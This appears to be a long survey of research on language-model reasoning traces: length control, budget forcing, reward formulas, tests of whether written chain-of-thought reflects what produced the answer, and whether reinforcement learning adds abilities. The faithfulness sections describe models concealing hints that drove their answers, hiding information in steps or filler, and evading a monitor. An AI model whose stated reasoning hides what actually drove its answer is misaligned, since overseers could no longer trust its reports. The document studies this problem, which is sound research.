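Extending the reasoning brought smaller gains. The standard version of s1 solved 15 AIME problems without intervention, 16 when the program added "Wait" twice, and 17 at best. Further additions did not help. Blocking the end marker too often can send the model into a loop. On MATH-500, accuracy stayed at 93.0% when the program added "Wait" twice, but fell to 90.2% when it blocked the marker without adding a word.

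Ending a trace can even raise accuracy if the model would otherwise never finish. In the programming tests by Twist and colleagues, 94% of the traces that used all 32,000 tokens had fallen into a loop of repeated text. The researchers tried limits from zero to 28,000 tokens. With the best limit for each model, CodeReason-7B's average accuracy was almost 20 points higher than with unrestricted reasoning, and three other models also improved. One of these, Llama-R1-8B, generated 61,000 tokens for every correct answer, down from about 300,000.

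These are upper estimates, because Twist and colleagues chose each limit after seeing the results. The best limit also varied widely. OpenReason-7B did best on average with no trace, while the larger Qwen models often kept improving on the hardest programming tasks as the limit rose. A developer would have to find a suitable limit for each model and kind of task.

Tight limits usually reduce the accuracy of models that do finish. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six recent models and found that accuracy dropped substantially as limits tightened. With effectively no limit, the models used, on average, from 4,844 tokens (Gemini 3 Flash) to 18,099 (Qwen 3.6 Plus). Models that wrote less when unrestricted tended to lose less accuracy, presumably because a given limit removed less of their reasoning.

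Twist and colleagues also describe less abrupt methods. One gives the reasoning and the answer separate budgets, and another decides during the run when to stop. Someone using a model through another company's service usually can't apply these methods and can only send a limit and rely on the service to enforce it. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), Claude never exceeded the limits it received through one such service, while DeepSeek-R1 exceeded a limit of 1,024 tokens in 79% of calls because nothing enforced it.

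### Training a model to follow the request

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used reinforcement learning to make a request in the prompt work. They started with a small reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters and a set of mathematics problems. To each problem they added "Think for N tokens", with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The model then received a reward for each response:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 · |tokens requested − tokens written|

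The table shows the reward when the prompt asks for 1,000 tokens.

| Answer | Tokens written | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 1,500 | 0.85 |
| Correct | 4,000 | 0.10 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | 0.00 |
| Wrong | 1,500 | −0.15 |

The factor 0.0003 sets the balance between accuracy and matching the requested length. A correct answer scores higher than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length, unless the correct answer misses that length by more than 3,333 tokens. A larger factor would make the model keep more closely to the requested length, at a greater risk to accuracy.

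After 700 training steps, the average length on mathematics problems was within about 3% of the requested length. Individual responses varied more, with a typical error (root mean square) of 18%, or about 180 tokens on a request for 1,000. Another 500 steps reduced this error to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at long lengths.

The control carried over only partly to other subjects. The average length was off by 21% on general reasoning questions and 41% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The largest errors on MMLU occurred with requests for long reasoning, which those questions seldom need. The extra training roughly halved both errors, although it also used only mathematics.

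L1 gained this control with little loss of accuracy, scoring about one point lower than a version of the same model trained with the same maximum length but no length requests. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, it scored 20 to 25 points higher than the original model under budget forcing. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute this partly to the fact that budget forcing often interrupts a calculation, while L1 has learned to reach a conclusion within the available length. L1 had also been trained on requests for short reasoning, unlike the model under budget forcing.

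The requested length affected what L1 wrote as well as how much. Words associated with checking and correcting were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones. One problem asked for the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. With 512 tokens requested, L1 added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, which led to a wrong answer of about 625.6. With 3,600 requested, it got the correct sum, 291,600, and the correct answer, 540. One pair of responses can't show that the extra length prevented the mistake, but longer reasoning leaves more room to find mistakes.

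A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a maximum. A correct answer that uses all the allowed tokens earns a reward of 0.5, a shorter correct answer earns more, and a wrong answer earns nothing. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the comparison model without length requests, and often used as little as half the tokens of the exact version.

Users still control L1's reasoning length with a sentence in the prompt, "Think for N tokens", and change only the number between requests. A similar sentence had little effect on DeepSeek-R1. Training made the sentence work in L1 by changing how the steps term in the formula, p(z | x, s), depends on s. L1's control over length therefore depends on both training and prompting. Because the length is set in the prompt, users can choose a different one for every question without training the model again.

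Marjanović and colleagues ran a small experiment that isolates the part played by the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 4 and 5 make 15 as (4 × 3) + 5 − 2. They compared four kinds of training:

- a reward for correct answers in the right format, as in DeepSeek-R1's training
- the same reward, with a token budget in the prompt
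- a budget in the prompt and an extra reward for staying under it
- a budget in the prompt and an extra reward for finishing within 100 tokens of it

Only the last kind taught the model to keep to its budget consistently. Seeing budgets in the prompt throughout training was not enough when the reward ignored them. The reward for staying under the budget produced very short responses, since almost any short response earned it. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the successful version also trained for 1,300 steps instead of 900 and started with a tolerance of 600 tokens that gradually narrowed to 100. The successful version's accuracy rose with the requested length but stayed below that of the model trained without budgets.

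Models may be able to learn to follow a length budget without reinforcement learning. *CtrlCoT* (2026) fine-tuned a model on several traces of different lengths for every problem, each labelled with its approximate token count, and reports that the model followed the budget a user requested. The s1 experiment also used labelled examples, but with only one trace per question. Harder questions tend to have longer traces, so s1 could largely predict the length from the question and had little need to learn what the limit meant. When the same question appears with several lengths, the model has to use the label to predict the length. This could explain why the training worked for *CtrlCoT* but not for s1, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

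A model can also learn a few levels of effort instead of exact numbers, like the effort settings in commercial products. *ORBIT* (2026) used reinforcement learning to develop a separate way of reasoning for each level, then trained a single model to reproduce them all. As with L1, the prompt selects among behaviours the model learned in training.

### The best length

Controlling how long a model reasons is most useful when the user knows what length to ask for. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that larger token budgets generally raised models' accuracy. On 25.8% of GPQA questions, however, Llama 3 8B answered correctly at one budget and incorrectly at a larger one. The paper treats these cases as overthinking, but lucky guesses can produce the same pattern. A model that guessed independently among four options at five budgets would go from right to wrong at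 least once on 64% of questions.

Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers can also mislead. Marjanović and colleagues found that correct traces were shorter on average in DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, but this could be because models write more on hard problems and get them wrong more often. To control for difficulty, they also compared different attempts at the same problem, and found that accuracy first rose with length and then fell. Even this does not show that shortening a long trace would improve it, because a model may write more while trying to recover from a mistake.

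In an s1 experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues drew new responses to each AIME problem until one had a short enough trace. Getting a trace under 3,500 tokens took an average of 655 attempts per problem. Accuracy fell as they allowed longer traces, whereas under budget forcing it rose. They suggest that the short traces came mostly from attempts that had started on the right track, so selecting for short traces also selected for good starts. Ending a trace early, as budget forcing can do, does not repair a bad start.

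Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing the length through training. They trained many versions of three small models, varying the method and strength of the penalty for long responses. In many cases, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. On the 2024 AIME, one version of Qwen3-4B averaged about 6,600 tokens and scored 24.7%, while the version without a penalty averaged over 12,000 and scored 19.5%. The pattern also appeared in programming, but it was not universal. For Qwen3-1.7B, the version without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best version with one.

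Nohara and colleagues then drew many answers to each question and looked at the most common one. Its accuracy kept rising with length, even where the accuracy of single answers had levelled off or fallen, although longer reasoning also scattered the individual answers more widely. For example, if a model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and each wrong answer in at most 15%, the most common answer is right even though most attempts fail. As with the step-by-step instruction, the best choice therefore depends partly on how people use the model. Moderate length may suit someone who takes one answer, while longer reasoning may suit someone who takes the most common of many.

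## Tests of whether the written steps produce the answer

A prompt that changes the form, method or length of the written steps has changed how a model reaches its answer only if the answer depends on those steps, meaning that the answer term in the formula, p(y | x, s, z), varies with z. To test this, researchers plant a hint in the question, damage the steps, replace them with meaningless text or change the model's weights, then check how the output changes. Each test can detect one way the steps fail to reflect what produced the answer, but steps that pass every test may still leave something out.

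### Planting a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the hint test to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who wrote prompts containing hints at a particular answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion. The hints changed models' answers on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, but the models did not mention them in their chains of thought. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

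Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Young kept only the cases in which the model switched to that answer and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the trace showed that the answer depended on the hint. The trace showed this in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

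DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. But Young used more explicit hints and broader judging criteria, and the provider may have updated the model, so the higher figures are weak evidence that reasoning models now disclose hints more often.

A second classification of the same traces shows how much the judging matters. A program searched for phrases connected with the hint, and three other language models judged the unclear cases.

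| Hint | Cases | Faithful according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful according to phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
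| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly all traces apparently mention the professor, but only about half present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Whether a mention alone makes a trace faithful depends on what the reader wants from the trace.

Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. A sixth kind of hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, produced 186 switches in about 6,000 runs. If chance produced as many switches for the other hints, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the table's first row. In those cases, the hint would have had no influence to include in the trace.

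In a second analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the trace and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its traces but never in its answers. Someone who reads only the answer would therefore miss most signs of the hint's influence. The search words included ordinary ones such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", so some matches were probably accidental, especially in long traces.

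A reasoning trace may mention one kind of hint and omit another, so no single disclosure rate describes a model. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which a simple classifier predicted whether the model would use the hint. The classifier used the network's internal state before the first word of the trace, and its predictions were as accurate as those of a language model that had read the whole trace. The hint therefore often changes the internal state before any reasoning appears. The trace may still contribute to the answer, because the hint could affect the answer by changing the steps.

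### Cutting and corrupting the steps

A more direct test changes the written steps, z, and keeps the question the same. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each chain of thought short after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. They also had another model insert a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.

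In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written steps, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. In this example, the answer depended on the steps.

The table gives results for four of the tasks. The last two columns are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all positions of the cut or mistake.

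| Task | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On LogiQA, the steps often determined the answer but hardly improved accuracy. A small gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the steps had no effect on the answer.

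Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their steps on most tasks. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found that reliance also varied with size in other models, but the pattern disappeared when they corrected for how often answers changed because the options were in a different order. On the corrected measure, unfaithfulness rose with accuracy. One reason is that a model that is right both with and without steps gives the same answer twice, which the measure counts as ignoring the steps even if the model used them.

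Corrupting a single step can also fail to show that the answer depends on the written steps, because long solutions repeat themselves. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could often recover the correct answer from the remaining steps. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), replacing a random step with unrelated text lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by corrupting a step and deleting everything after it, so that later steps can't lead the model back to the correct answer. Young cites work that found that reasoning has less influence beyond 70% to 85% of the chain's length.

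A test can also overstate how much the answer depends on the written steps. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models finished solutions to GSM8K problems, most of which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 points, but by only 4 points when the answer line was removed beforehand. Most of the apparent dependence on late steps was therefore dependence on the answer line.

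Garcia then kept all the steps correct and changed only the stated answer. Several models with about 7 billion parameters got almost every problem wrong because they repeated the false answer. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, repeated it 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so about 1% of the time. These models were reading solutions that someone else had written. When they wrote their own, fewer than 5% of answers were settled early. A model may therefore work through its steps when writing but copy the last line when reading, and a test that edits finished text measures only how it reads.

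### Replacing the steps with filler

Written steps might help simply because they give the network more tokens to compute with, regardless of their content. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with rows of dots. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight tasks and fell slightly on some. Wei and colleagues had earlier tried a variant with dots and found similar results.

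*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers can learn to use such filler. A small network was trained to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits sum to a multiple of ten in every position. For example, 12, 35 and 63 qualify, because 1 + 3 + 6 and 2 + 5 + 3 both make 10. The network solved the task perfectly with dots before the answer and failed without them. It learned to use the dots only from training data that split the problem into independent parts, and not from solutions in which each step used the previous one. This fits the theory that filler gives a network more room for parallel work but cannot take it beyond TC0, as written steps can.

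Large models can now use filler, such as dots, to answer more accurately without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave models five examples and then a question, with dots, numbers or letters between each question and its answer. One task was to solve short chains of equations, such as finding 3da − 79 from ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. When the task was to add a number to a remembered fact, such as Mozart's age at death, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. Accuracy on adding two remembered facts rose by only 3 points, and filler placed before the question did not help.

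The network does use the positions of the dots. When Brauer and colleagues copied its internal state at those positions from one set of equations into another, the answer changed in 35% of cases, though usually not to the first set's answer.

A prompt can make a model write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, not to reason in words and showed it examples with filler. It wrote filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% when it counted to 25, compared with 28.7% without filler. The prompt improved the answers through text that doesn't show how the model found them.

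### Invalid worked examples

A related question is whether the reasoning in a prompt's worked examples has to be correct. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) rewrote every example by hand so that its reasoning no longer made sense. If models learned how to reason from the examples, this should have removed most of the benefit. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) summarizes earlier findings as showing that invalid reasoning in the examples made little difference. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused the invalid examples on GSM8K, where ChatGPT scored 79.2% and GPT-4 89.5%, about the same as with valid ones.

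These experiments changed the prompt, s, rather than the steps the model wrote, z. A model can copy the layout of a nonsensical example and still do its own arithmetic correctly. The result therefore fits the account by Genewein and colleagues, in which a prompt is evidence about what kind of text comes next. It does not show that errors in the model's own steps are harmless, and the inserted mistakes on AQuA suggest that they are not.

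### Removing a step from the weights

Editing a written step doesn't remove the model's knowledge of what the step said. In 2025, Tutek and colleagues therefore devised a test that uses unlearning, which here means training the model to make the words of one step less probable. They then ask the question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, they conclude that the model had been using the content of that step internally. The test applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without steps.

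Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether unlearning unrelated text also changes a model's answers. Asked which object refracts light, the model chose eyeglasses. It changed its answer after unlearning the step about eyeglasses refracting light, but also after unlearning an unrelated sentence about things taking decades to decompose. Across four datasets, Llama 3 8B changed its answer on 36.3% of questions after unlearning real steps and on 22.1% after unlearning irrelevant ones. The 14-point difference is better evidence that the steps produce the answer than the 36.3% alone, and it was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model.

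The test can show that the written steps match knowledge behind the model's direct answer. Unlike the others, it does not test whether writing the steps produced the answer.

### When a trace omits the hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a chain of thought unfaithful whenever it omits a hint. A short text can't describe everything that happens in a network, so an account may be incomplete and still reflect part of what produced the answer. In their experiments with three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought that followed a hint failed to mention it. Yet some of these chains affected the answer, because replacing them with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and up to 60% in some.

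They also separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the steps. Call the question x and the steps the model writes for it z, and write x′ and z′ for the question with the hint and the steps that follow it. For the probability p of the hinted answer,

direct effect = p(x′, z) − p(x, z)

indirect effect = p(x, z′) − p(x, z)

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint to the question but keeping the steps written without it. The indirect effect is measured by keeping the original question but inserting the steps written with the hint present. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets, although the steps did not mention the professor. Its size relative to the direct effect varied between models and tasks.

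This is good evidence that text can carry the influence of a hint it doesn't name, but weaker evidence that the argument in the text carries that influence. If the altered steps state the hinted answer, a model may simply copy that answer, as the smaller models did in Garcia's experiment.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that repeated sampling often produces a chain of thought that mentions the hint. With the professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts on almost 90% of questions. But a model that mentions a hint in only 10% of its outputs, independently each time, would do so at least once in 16 attempts on 81% of questions, and someone who read a single output would usually find no mention of the hint. For hints in metadata or visual marks, more attempts made little difference in the small models.

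### Tasks the model cannot do without steps

The case for trusting written steps is strongest when the model can't reach the answer without them, because it then has to do some of the necessary work in the text. Lanham and colleagues found less faithful reasoning on easier versions of addition tasks, and their model relied most on its steps in AQuA, where it did poorly when answering directly. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Emmons and colleagues arguing that models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor on tasks that require a chain of thought.

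Whether a task requires written steps depends on the model as well as the task. In tests by Ariel and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had to write something to solve roughly 40% of the MATH-500 problems, but the steps may have been optional for most of the others. For a more capable model, steps would probably be optional on a larger share of the problems, and filler can increase that share further.

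Written steps don't help with every difficult task. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked models to count identical items in a long row. Across 77 models, turning reasoning on did not change the median counting limit, although it used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan argue that a written note helps only if the model can tie it to a place in the input, which it can't do when the items are identical.

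Even when the answer depends on the written steps, the model may be using something other than their ordinary meaning. To test one form of this, Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the steps. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the exact wording. That result covers one model from 2023, and Young cites later work showing that language models can hide information in their steps. These tests also provide little evidence about which sentences in a long trace affected the answer, since several may support the same conclusion.

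### Attempts to make steps more faithful

Some methods change only how the model answers. Young reports that Radhakrishnan and colleagues improved faithfulness by having models break a question into smaller questions first. Lyu and colleagues had a model translate the question into computer code and let a program calculate the answer, which guarantees that the answer follows from the code. This works only for questions that can be expressed as code. In 2024, Tanneru and colleagues compared prompts, fine-tuning and edits to activations. Young cites their study as evidence that faithful reasoning is hard to achieve and verify.

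Training can also make the steps less faithful. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2025) found that fine-tuning models for particular tasks lowered average faithfulness across four datasets. Their tests cut, reword or replace steps, so if the fine-tuned models needed their steps less, the cause that Bentham and colleagues identified may explain part of the decline.

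Reinforcement learning has mixed effects. According to Young, the Anthropic researchers found that rewarding correct answers made traces mention hints somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled off. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured dependence on the steps before and after such training. Their score is

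(1/T) · Σ_k D(p_k, p_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, p_k is the probability of the model's answer after the first k of them, and D measures the difference between two probabilities. If the answer is as probable at the start as at the end, the score is zero.

Training Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks lowered the score on 19 of them. The score rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks with low final scores, training the model to answer without reasoning improved accuracy about as much as training it with reasoning. Rewarding correct answers can therefore teach a model to write unnecessary steps.

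Fine-tuning on a small set of good reasoning traces before reinforcement learning raised the score, and so did adding the score to the reward, without reducing accuracy. This is better evidence for training than any of these studies provides for prompting, though it comes from small models.

Rewarding a model for passing a faithfulness test can make its written reasoning worse. *CRoS* (2026) reports that rewards based on cutting the steps led models to write shorter, less informative steps, and that rewards based on inserted mistakes reduced exploration and self-correction. A model that notices an inserted mistake and corrects it will keep its original answer, which the test counts as ignoring the steps. Training a model to pass this test can therefore discourage useful checking.

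## Experiments that change reasoning by training

Developers of reasoning models usually reward correct final answers, which is simpler than rewarding faithfulness. This training lengthens a model's reasoning traces and makes its answers more accurate. Researchers disagree about whether it gives the model new abilities or makes existing ones dependable. The distinction matters for prompting because a prompt can only bring out abilities that the weights already support.

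### How rewarding correct answers makes a reasoning model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model without any human-written solutions. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to predict text, and produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1.

In each training step, the model wrote 16 outputs for each of 32 questions. A program rewarded outputs for a correct answer and, separately, for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. In mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming, it ran the code on test cases. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

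The training then compared each output with the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are correct and, ignoring format, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, with a limit on how much the model can change at once. If all 16 outputs are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

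DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, producing about 5.3 million outputs, at an estimated cost of $202,000. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The prompt template included an instruction to reason before answering, much like a step-by-step instruction, but it stayed the same throughout training, so the gain came from the weights. The 15.6% probably understates what was possible before this training, because DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2%.

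The traces grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest checking, such as "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. Some of that increase may reflect the longer traces. The word "wait", which the s1 program inserts to prolong reasoning, was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. In one trace, the model wrote "Wait, wait" while solving an equation with nested square roots, then went back to the original equation.

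The traces also mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of more readable traces, then added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the traces in one language. Mathematics accuracy stayed about the same and programming accuracy fell slightly.

That reward may explain why, in ReasonIF, DeepSeek-R1 obeyed every instruction about language but never obeyed one to write its trace in capitals or JSON. L1 likewise followed requests for a particular length after training rewarded it for doing so.

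### One attempt and a hundred

If a base model occasionally finds the right solution, reinforcement learning may only teach it to do so regularly. To test this, researchers give the model many attempts before and after training and count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

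The table applies this to an invented test with two problems.

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average accuracy, 1 attempt | Average accuracy, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 3% | 6.5% | 98% |
| After training | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 55% |

Training has made the model much better for someone who asks once. But the model has almost lost the ability to solve problem B, which it previously had a 95% chance of solving at least once in 100 attempts.

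In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

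With enough attempts, a model will sometimes reach a correct number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. They conclude that current methods make a model find its existing solutions more efficiently without adding new ones. Fine-tuning on traces from a stronger model, by contrast, raised accuracy at every number of attempts.

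Other results also suggest that models have much of the ability before training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. It reports that the original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports significant gains in mathematics from training on a single problem, which can hardly have taught the model much mathematics.

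### Replies to Yue

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that training lets a model solve some new problems but stops it from solving others, so a total would hide the gains. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem cannot improve this chance, but it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already produces most often, which can stop it from solving other problems.

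The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, first with the method DeepSeek used and then with a version that focuses on problems the model rarely or never solves. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500.

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.5 | 83.8 | 88.2 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| Standard method | 77.5 | 84.6 | 86.6 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
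| Concentrating on unsolved problems | 75.6 | 86.3 | 89.4 | 94.8 | 96.6 |

The standard method fell behind the original model at eight attempts, while the modified method stayed ahead throughout but scored about two points lower than the standard method on a single attempt. Stopping training early also helped. In a standard run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and lowered accuracy at 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%.

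Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some of these, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems that it could solve before. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so some of the new solutions may have been possible before training, but rare.

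Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial base model was trained on, so it is hard to tell what is new to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

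On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved success on a single attempt but not within 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, it improved success within 128 attempts by up to 42 points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the original models could sometimes solve. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which they could almost never solve, did not bring the same gains. This fits how the method works, since it trains the model toward the better outputs in a group, and there are none when every output is wrong.

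This is the best explanation of the conflicting results so far. Reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, but mostly to problems slightly harder than those it can already solve. Standard mathematics benchmarks resemble much of the text that base models were trained on, so they are poor tests for new abilities. However, the models tested had only 100 million parameters and were given a single kind of problem, so the limit may be different in large models.

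Evidence from inside the networks is mixed. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions and trained a simple classifier to detect them from the model's internal state. The classifier did about equally well at every stage, which suggests that the model's internal representation of these mistakes did not change. But accuracy on single attempts rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. The findings are compatible because a model can develop new features while still representing arithmetic mistakes the same way.

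For most users, the gain on a single attempt matters more than the dispute. A model that is right once in 100 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right. People can do this for code with good tests, but not for most questions they ask a chatbot.

### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if the training problems require it. *Composition-RL* chained pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69% of three-problem chains, according to the 2026 paper, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the same kind of number game as the token-budget training experiment. Its models learned to handle more numbers than in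 training and expressions with unfamiliar structures, though some structures remained difficult.

The results in *OMEGA* (2025) are less encouraging. Its models trained on separate mathematical skills and often reached about 70% on each. Training brought no improvement on problems that combined two of these skills, finding greatest common divisors and finding the roots of polynomials. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Unlike these models, those in *Composition-RL* had practised chaining, which may account for much of the difference.

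Zhang and colleagues also found that a small amount of earlier exposure can determine whether reinforcement learning enables a model to transfer arithmetic to an unfamiliar type of story. When such stories made up 0.1% of the original training data or less, the transfer did not occur, even though half of the problems used in reinforcement learning were of that type. When they made up 1%, it did, including on problems far longer than the examples of that type in the original data. This resembles the theoretical limit on prompts, which cannot draw on a task that was absent from training. Reinforcement learning also needs some earlier exposure to build on, even though it changes the weights.

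### Training models to follow instructions about their reasoning

A model can answer correctly without obeying rules about its reasoning trace, and the models in ReasonIF mostly ignored such rules. Kwon and colleagues tried to correct this by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on its own traces, edited to obey the rules. Software could make some of the edits, such as converting letters to capitals, and another language model translated or shortened the text.

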